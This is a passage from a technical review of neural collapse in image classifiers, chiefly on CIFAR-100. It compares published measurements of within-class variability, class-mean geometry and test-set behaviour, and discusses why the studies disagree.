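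Tirer and colleagues give some theoretical support for the general trend. They prove that, under mean-squared error, within-class variability decreases with depth if training adds and optimises one layer at a time. They illustrated this on CIFAR-10 with a ten-layer perceptron, using cross-entropy. Standard training optimises all the layers together, so the proof does not cover the networks discussed here.

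Depth also affects when a layer collapses. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that in a small perceptron trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest. The earlier layers collapsed later and seemed to level off at a positive variance.

### The CIFAR-100 exceptions in 2023

CIFAR-100 departed from the pattern. Parker and colleagues saw no significant decrease in within-class variability over training and describe the NC1 data as largely noisy. They call this the most striking of several unusual behaviours on the dataset and recommend testing other difficult datasets, such as TinyImageNet.

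Second, NC4 reached zero only in the final layers, but in shallower ones on MNIST and SVHN. The paper interprets this as evidence that the harder dataset needs the network's full depth. This finding is easier to explain than the first, because an early layer can contain the information needed to separate the classes, but in a form that the nearest-class-mean rule cannot use.

### The 2026 perceptron

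Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto followed the 2023 recipe for a perceptron with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. They trained for 300 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 128, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table gives their values for the last hidden layer, from initialisation to the terminal phase. A unit is silent for a class if it outputs zero for every training image of that class.

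| Dataset | NC1 | NC2, Frobenius distance | Units silent for an average class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 | 19% → 26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 21% → 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 | 14% → 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 | 20% → 56% |

After training began, NC1 was lower in deeper layers and fell at every layer as training continued. On CIFAR-100, the article's tabulated values imply that NC1 fell by more than four orders of magnitude and NC2 by a factor of 6.7. The ranges given in the article's text, two to three orders of magnitude for NC1 and a factor of 2.6 to 5.2 for NC2, fit only the ten-class datasets.

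According to the same sentence, NC4 fell from roughly 0.9 to below 0.001. The starting value matches the chance level for ten classes, but the chance level for 100 classes is 0.99. The article gives no separate NC4 value for CIFAR-100, so the final figure may also describe only the ten-class datasets.

The NC2 distance falls from 1.27 in an untrained network to a final value of 0.19. At 1.27, the class means are spread over about 4 of the 99 possible axes, and at 0.19 they are spread over about 95. The final value is still slightly above the 0.15 expected for random directions at this width.

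The final NC1 on CIFAR-100 is surprisingly the lowest of the four datasets, although the formula gives higher values for more classes at the same relative noise. For the idealised features of the earlier worked example, the relative noise would be about 300 times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Having 500 images per class instead of 5,000 may make it easier for features of the same class to cluster together, but the study did not vary the number of images.

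Weight decay probably contributed little, since its strength, 10⁻⁵, was a fiftieth of the value used in the 2020 runs. Mean-squared error pushes the scores for all images of a class towards the same values, so it can reduce NC1 even with little weight decay.

### Why the two studies disagree on NC1

The recipes are close enough that the perceptron results should agree, as far as the published details show:

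| | Parker and colleagues | Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Perceptron, VGG11, ResNet18 | Perceptron |
| Loss, optimiser and weight decay | Mean-squared error, SGD, 10⁻⁵ | The same |
| Epochs | Not stated, trained to the terminal phase | 300 |
| Peak learning rate | Not stated | 0.05 |
| Random seeds | Not stated | 10 |
| Features used | Possibly a random sample | Training set |
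| NC1 formula | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | The same |
| Pseudo-inverse | Singular value decomposition, cut-off not stated | Method not stated |

Neither article tests an explanation, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto do not discuss the disagreement, but details in the papers make some explanations less likely.

Architecture cannot fully explain the missing fall, because Parker and colleagues describe it as a feature of their CIFAR-100 models in general, and one of these was almost the same perceptron. The choice of random seed is also unlikely to have hidden such a large effect in three different networks.

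Training length could matter. Zhou and colleagues found in 2022 that NC1 on CIFAR-100 was about 1,000 times higher in a narrow network after 100 epochs than in a wide one after 800. If the 2023 runs stopped soon after fitting the training images, their final NC1 could have been well above 0.0013. Shorter training would explain a smaller fall in NC1, but it wouldn't explain why NC1 didn't fall at all.

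The 2023 study's NC4 result also casts doubt on the apparent lack of a fall in NC1. Suppose its perceptron started with an NC1 near 48, like the one in 2026. At that value, the nearest-class-mean rule would misclassify more than four in five training images for the idealised features. Yet NC4 reached zero in the final layers of networks that had fitted their training data, so the rule must have classified almost all those images correctly. Either the true NC1 fell substantially, or a few axes on which the class means barely differ kept the measured value high.

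Sampling is another possible cause. In their appendix, Parker and colleagues do not make clear whether they computed the metrics from all the feature vectors or from a random sample. They also do not say which layers any sampling applied to, or whether they sampled images or coordinates. They had a practical reason to sample in the convolutional networks, where a covariance matrix for 65,536 coordinates has 4.3 billion entries, compared with 16.8 million for the perceptron's matrices.

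Using few images per class would make NC1 too low early in training, because errors in the estimated class means would look like real differences between classes. This would hide part of the later fall in NC1. It could have affected the convolutional networks, but it is a less plausible explanation for the perceptron.

The pseudo-inverse is the most plausible explanation, but this is a conjecture. NC1 is sensitive to the cut-off below which the software treats an eigenvalue of Σ_B as zero. This problem is especially likely with CIFAR-100, which has up to 99 real axes, most of them with very little signal at the start of training. The cut-off may exclude these weak axes at first and include them later, as training spreads out the class means.

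An original example shows how this could hide a real fall:

1. At initialisation, 5 strong axes have a noise-to-signal ratio of 10, and 94 weak ones have a ratio of 50. The true NC1 is 47.5.
2. The cut-off removes the weak axes, so the measured NC1 is only 0.5.
3. Later in training, all 99 axes pass the cut-off, each with a ratio of 0.5. The true and measured NC1 are both 0.495.

The true value has fallen 96-fold, but the measured value has hardly changed. If axes moved in and out of the calculation between layers or checkpoints, the curves would also look noisy. With ten classes there are only nine real axes, so this problem should be rarer. Rounding errors alone would explain the results less well, because they create false axes on every dataset and the ten-class curves were clean.

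The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 values. A final NC2 of 0.19 is compatible with up to three completely empty axes. If the calculation left out one weak axis with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, including it would raise NC1 from 0.0013 to about 0.011. The starting NC1 of 48.1 is even less certain, because the class means varied mainly along about four axes at that point. The evidence therefore supports a large fall in NC1 much better than it supports the exact factor of 37,000.

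The wider evidence favours the 2026 result, because NC1 also fell on CIFAR-100 in the 2020 and 2022 runs, with other losses and architectures. Researchers could settle the question by rerunning the 2023 perceptron and computing both the CDNV and the trace at every checkpoint. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu preferred the CDNV for this kind of work because it is usually more numerically stable.

### Silent units

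Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that many units in the last hidden layer stop responding to whole classes. The units use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. On CIFAR-100, an average of 819 of the 4,096 units were unresponsive to a given class at initialisation. This average fell to 227 at an intermediate checkpoint labelled 90% (presumably training accuracy), then rose to 2,278 in the terminal phase, or 56% of the layer, about twice the share on the other datasets.

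In the terminal phase, 4,095 of the 4,096 units were silent for some CIFAR-100 classes and active for others, so the 56% is not due to a large block of permanently dead units. The high count is not very surprising, because with 100 classes, almost any unit that is often silent will be active for at least one.

One of the two suggested explanations is that neural collapse itself makes units silent. ReLU features cannot be negative, and theoretical models of such features predict class means that overlap very little. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no unit has a positive value in both. If all 100 class means were exactly perpendicular, each unit could be active for at most one class, so on average at least 99% of units would be silent for a given class. The observed 56% is far below that, but a unit that responds weakly to one image in 500 counts as active even though it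 adds almost nothing to the overlap.

The units that were already silent before training may be dying ReLU units, which are stuck at zero regardless of the input. The study did not test other activation functions, so its results cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of ReLU.

### Correlation patterns between units

The 2026 study is mainly about how the units of a layer vary together. For each class, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto compute the absolute value of the correlation between every pair of units over that class's training images. They call the resulting network of links the class's functional connectome, a term from brain imaging.

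To compare two connectomes, the method keeps the strongest links in each that join all the units without forming a loop. A layer with 4,096 units has 4,095 such links. The distance between the connectomes is the mean squared difference between their two sorted lists of link strengths. Sorting discards the identity of the units, so two classes that use entirely different units can still have a distance of zero.

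They measured variability within a class by splitting its images at random into two halves and taking the mean squared difference between the halves' connectomes. On CIFAR-100, this difference rose from 0.00047 to 0.0068 in the last hidden layer, so the typical difference between corresponding links grew from about 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the connectomes of different classes also rose, from 0.0043 to 0.0225.

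The rise was uneven across pairs of classes. In the terminal phase, the standard deviation of the between-class distances was 96% of their mean, so the connectomes did not approach the equal spacing that NC2 describes for the class means.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto describe the growing variability within classes as the opposite of what NC1 would suggest. They compared NC1 with the ratio of within-class to between-class difference. On the ten-class datasets, the two measures moved in opposite directions quite consistently, with a rank correlation of −0.89 or −0.90. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was only −0.21. NC1 ended lower and the variability ended higher, but they did not move steadily in opposite directions along the way.

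The correlations of silent units are undefined, so the paper sets them to zero, which makes classes with different numbers of silent units look far apart. To correct for this, it keeps only the units that were silent for fewer than 20% of classes. Both measures still rose, but on CIFAR-100 the correction left only 161 of the 4,096 units, and the paper calls these results less reliable. Among those units, the ratio of within-class to between-class difference rose only from 0.57 to 0.68.

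The correction may also miss units that are nearly silent. A unit that responds to only one of a class's 500 images is active in one half of the split and silent in the other, so its links differ between the halves even if the features as a whole have become more compact. More such units would increase the measured within-class variability, and the 20% rule would not necessarily remove them.

### What NC1 leaves out

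The two findings are compatible because NC1 measures the size of the deviations from the class mean, while correlations describe their pattern. If training made every deviation 1,000 times smaller and left the class means in place, NC1 would fall by a factor of a million but every correlation would stay the same. Under exact collapse, no variation would remain, so the correlations would be undefined.

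A unit's correlations can also depend on variation in all 4,096 dimensions, while NC1 covers at most 99 of them on CIFAR-100. Mean-squared error with weak weight decay does little to reduce variation in the remaining directions, so they may contain much of the variation behind the changing connectomes. The study did not report Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which would have shown whether the total spread shrank as well.

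Features can therefore have a very low NC1 and still differ from image to image in an organised way. The 2026 results do not show that this remaining variation carries useful information, such as whether an otter is swimming or lying on a rock. The rising difference between random halves of a class could equally mean that the pattern has become noisier.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto acknowledge that they used only one random split per seed, one loss and one type of network, and that they did not vary the sample size, activation function or weight decay. They also stress that their results are purely correlational and do not show that neural collapse causes the changes in the connectomes. They suggest repeating the experiment with LeakyReLU or GELU, activation functions that avoid the exact zeros behind silent units.

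## Test images and structure that survives the collapse

Most NC1 and NC2 measurements on CIFAR-100 use training images. They provide little information about new images, because a network can cluster the features of the 500 training photographs of otters without doing the same for the 100 test photographs. Even on the training images, collapse is incomplete, and the small differences that remain among the features can contain more detail about what the images depict than the labels do.

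### Why test features need not collapse

If all 100 test images of otters had the same feature vector, the network would give them all the same label, and its accuracy on otters would be either 0% or 100%. Real networks get some otters right and others wrong, so NC1 on test images cannot reach zero. NC4 can still reach zero if the network and the nearest-class-mean rule agree on every image, even when both are wrong.

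The following original calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a network has collapsed exactly on the CIFAR-100 training set and has a test accuracy of 66%, about that of the 2020 ResNet50. Suppose also that every test feature lies exactly on one of the 100 training means, but 34% of them lie on the mean of a wrong class. The table gives NC1 and NC2 computed with the test images' own class means, and NC4 computed with the training means.

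| Metric | Training images | Test images, errors spread over all classes | Test images, errors only within the superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| NC2, Frobenius distance | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| NC4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NC2 on test images therefore depends on which mistakes the network makes. If it confuses otters mainly with seals and beavers, the test means of those classes move towards each other and the simplex becomes uneven.

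### Two kinds of test collapse

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran distinguish collapse on the training set from collapse on new images, and define two forms of collapse on new images. In weak test collapse, the feature of every new image converges to one of C points, not necessarily the right one. In strong test collapse, it converges to the point for the image's most probable class. The example in the table has weak collapse but not strong collapse.

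Both definitions require collapse to occur for a training set of any fixed size as training time goes to infinity. This makes strong collapse unrealistic, since a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as accurately as the best possible classifier. Weak collapse is possible in principle, because one could replace a trained network's features with a one-hot vector of its own prediction. But Hui and colleagues consider it unlikely in an ordinary network, which would have to map a continuous range of images to a few isolated points.

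They tested this with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, trained with cross-entropy and SGD for 80,000 steps (about 205 epochs) without augmentation. They measured collapse as the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. For the weak form, they replaced the class means with the centres of ten clusters found among the test features. The training curve approached zero. Neither test curve did, although the weak measure was lower than the strong one.

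They found the same gap between training and test images with other networks and on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and STL-10. They did not test CIFAR-100, where higher test error should make the gap larger. Their ratio also includes variation that does not affect the last layer's output, so it can overstate how much of the variation in test features affects predictions. Even on training images, the ratio did not always become negligible, for example with VGG11 on CIFAR-10.

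Galanti and colleagues reported that features also cluster on test images. Hui and colleagues reply that this is not collapse by their definition, which requires the variance to vanish for a training set of fixed size.

### Measurements on CIFAR-100 test images

Few studies have published NC1 or NC2 values for ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. The 2020 study measured NC4 on test images, and the 2026 perceptron study used only training images.

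*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) measures the CDNV, the pairwise version of NC1, in each layer of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100C, a set of CIFAR-100 test images with added corruptions such as noise and blur. It reports the results as curves, without tabulated values. It includes a reference for uncorrupted images only for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell from the CIFAR-100C curves how much of the spread comes from the corruption and how much would appear on any new image.

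A more useful experiment would compute NC1, NC2 and NC4 on both the training and test images at every checkpoint of one CIFAR-100 run. It should exclude the 891 test images with near-copies in the training set, because their features probably lie unusually close to the training means.

### Does training collapse predict test accuracy?

Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse is mainly a result of optimisation and that its connection to generalisation is unclear. They trained ResNet18 networks on 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run when the loss reached 10⁻⁶. With more training images, the test features became more compact and the training features less so. The networks that had collapsed most on their training sets therefore did worst on new images.

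More training images improve a classifier but also give it more features to bring together in a limited time, so this result does not show that collapse is harmful. Hui and colleagues expect the training variance to reach zero for every size of training set if training continues indefinitely.

Zhou and colleagues accept that test features do not collapse, but argue that collapse on the training set still predicts test performance for large networks. Their evidence is that the four losses they compared gave nearly the same CIFAR-10 test accuracy in the widest networks after 800 epochs.

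The two findings are compatible because Hui and colleagues changed the amount of data, while Zhou and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the loss, width and training time. Collapse on the training data may well go with higher accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' runs, but those runs don't separate the effect of collapse from the effects of width and training time.

Collapse alone is not enough for good test accuracy. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a 2021 random-label experiment as evidence that networks can collapse regardless of what the images show. A network can't learn anything from random labels that would help it classify new images. According to the summary in *CÆNL* (2026), Hong and Ling conclude that shallow ReLU networks can also collapse yet generalise poorly when the signal in the data is weak.

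Collapse is also not necessary for good test accuracy. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one epoch on very large datasets. These networks never fit their training set, so they do not collapse on it, but they can match the test accuracy of networks that do. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) also reports generalisation without collapse. It argues that generalisation is better explained by flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and that collapse is only one way to reach a flat solution.

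*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty that suppresses collapse. A geometric measure of generalisation, computed from the class scores, worked in both cases. This is weaker evidence because it concerns the measure rather than test accuracy, and because the network with the penalty was trained on 40,000 images instead of 50,000.

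In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, reassigning classes to different corners of the simplex changed test accuracy. This suggests that equally collapsed networks can perform differently, but they judged collapse by 100% training accuracy and a training loss near zero, which does not guarantee equal values of NC1. On CIFAR-10, they found that the margins between pairs of classes varied widely late in training. Their theory depends on this variation, because in an exact simplex with fully collapsed features, all pairs have the same margin and reassigning the classes would not change their bound on accuracy.

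For CIFAR-100, a low training NC1 is therefore a poor substitute for measuring test accuracy. NC1 is most informative when comparing two networks with the same training images, labels and architecture, but even then another factor may explain both the collapse and the accuracy.

### Transfer to finer labels

Collapse should matter more if the features are reused for a second task. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort ten classes into two groups of five. If the network mapped every new image to one of two points, no classifier using those features could exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes. The same limit applies to a CIFAR-100 network trained on the 20 superclasses, because each of its 20 points would represent five classes.

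To test this, they trained a ResNet18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to distinguish objects (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) from animals (bird, cat, frog and horse). They saved copies of the network at several stages and retrained each one on 10,000 other images to distinguish all eight classes. For each copy, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result. Copies with more collapse on the original training images had lower test accuracy on the eight classes. A small perceptron showed the same pattern when trained first to separate odd from even MNIST digits, then to classify all ten digits.

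The 20% limit does not apply directly to these results, because retraining changed the whole network and could separate the features again. The more collapsed copies had also trained longer on the first task, which may have made their weights harder to adapt for reasons other than collapse. The experiment shows that stopping earlier can give a better starting point for a finer task, but not that collapse is the cause.

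*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* describes a trade-off in which tight, well-separated classes can help a network detect unfamiliar images, but the same compression may remove details needed for another task.

### Recovering the original classes from merged labels

Yang and colleagues found that much of this detail can survive. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs by index number, so that airplane and dog, for example, shared a label, and trained a ResNet18 on the five labels for 350 epochs. NC1 and NC2, calculated for those labels, fell as in ordinary training.

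They also measured the average squared distance between the features of every pair of original classes. At epoch 20, images of the same original class were already close together, while airplanes and dogs were still apart. The merged classes came together later. At the end of training, two airplanes were still closer on average than an airplane and a dog, and the difference remained after 1,000 epochs.

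A second experiment split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The features again first formed ten clusters based on image content, and separated by label only later. Traces of the ten original classes remained at the end.

To find out how much information the merged network had kept, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels:

1. They reduced the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve their distances.
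2. Within each merged class, they used k-means clustering to divide the images into two groups. This gave ten reconstructed labels.
3. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features with these labels.
4. They tested it on the original ten-class test set, using the assignment of groups to class names that gave the highest accuracy.

The classifier reached more than 93% test accuracy, close to that of a ResNet18 trained on all ten labels. Without any structure inside the merged classes, even a network that always chose the right merged class would reach only about 50%. The method required knowing that each merged class contained two original classes.

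This result is compatible with a very low NC1. Suppose that airplanes and dogs lie on opposite sides of their shared mean, each at a distance of 1% of the length of the centred class means, and that the other pairs are arranged the same way. With no other spread, NC1 would be at most 0.00008, but a linear classifier could still separate airplanes from dogs perfectly. The original classes may also differ by more than NC1 indicates, because with five labels it measures spread in at most four of the 512 dimensions of a standard ResNet18's features, whereas the distances between original classes include all 512.

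The result held for DenseNet121 as well as ResNet18, but not for a VGG network, which did not separate the original classes even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why. The strength of the effect also depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

They prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clusters of artificial data with two labels. After training, features from the same cluster are much closer together than features from different clusters with the same label. But the theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, and the number of training examples can't exceed the cube root of the input dimension. For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 inputs, the limit would be 14 images. The result illustrates how the structure can form but does not explain why it survives long training on real data.

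### CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses

Most of the paired classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment had little in common, but CIFAR-100's official superclasses group similar classes. Yang and colleagues used these superclasses to test whether a network also keeps similar classes apart when they share a label. They trained a ResNet18 on the 20 superclass labels and plotted the features of each superclass with t-SNE.

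The separation was only partial. In the superclass "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the non-insect invertebrates, crabs and lobsters overlapped, while the other three classes were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues instead merged the 100 classes at random into 20 groups of five, the original classes were much easier to tell apart.

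The structure that survives therefore depends on how different the images look, as well as on the labels. This evidence is mainly visual, and t-SNE plots can exaggerate or hide gaps between clusters. Yang and colleagues also ran the recovery test on CIFAR-100 with classes merged by index number, but they plot the accuracies without stating them in the text.

The similarity of the merged classes may also explain why collapse looked more harmful in Hui and colleagues' transfer experiment. They put cats and horses under one label, whereas Yang and colleagues paired airplanes with dogs. Hui and colleagues report that training only a new linear classifier on their merged-label features worked much worse than retraining the whole network, while a linear classifier was enough for Yang and colleagues. The studies also differ in the number of labels and images, so only a direct comparison could show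 how much similarity matters.

A later set of measurements offers indirect evidence that superclasses collapse less tightly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports collapse metrics for a VGG13 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 with either set of labels:

| Network | Labels | Variability collapse | Standard deviation of cosines between class means |
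|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 100 classes | 0.0079 | 0.105 |
| VGG13 | 20 superclasses | 0.0095 | 0.068 |
| Vision transformer | 100 classes | 0.0124 | 0.132 |
| Vision transformer | 20 superclasses | 0.0152 | 0.240 |

If the variability values follow the standard NC1 formula, they almost certainly describe training images, because ordinary test errors alone would make them much larger. The values for the two sets of labels are similar, but the formula gives lower values when there are fewer classes. For the idealised features in the earlier worked example, NC1 is 5.4 times as high with 100 classes as with 20 at the same relative noise. The superclass networks' slightly higher values therefore imply about 6.5 times as much within-class variance, relative to the squared length of the class means, as in the 100-class networks.

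We would expect this if otters, seals and whales kept slightly different positions within their shared superclass. But each superclass also has 2,500 training images instead of 500, which could slow the collapse by itself. Training on 20 random groups of five classes would help separate the two explanations, since each label would still have 2,500 images and only the similarity of the merged classes would change.
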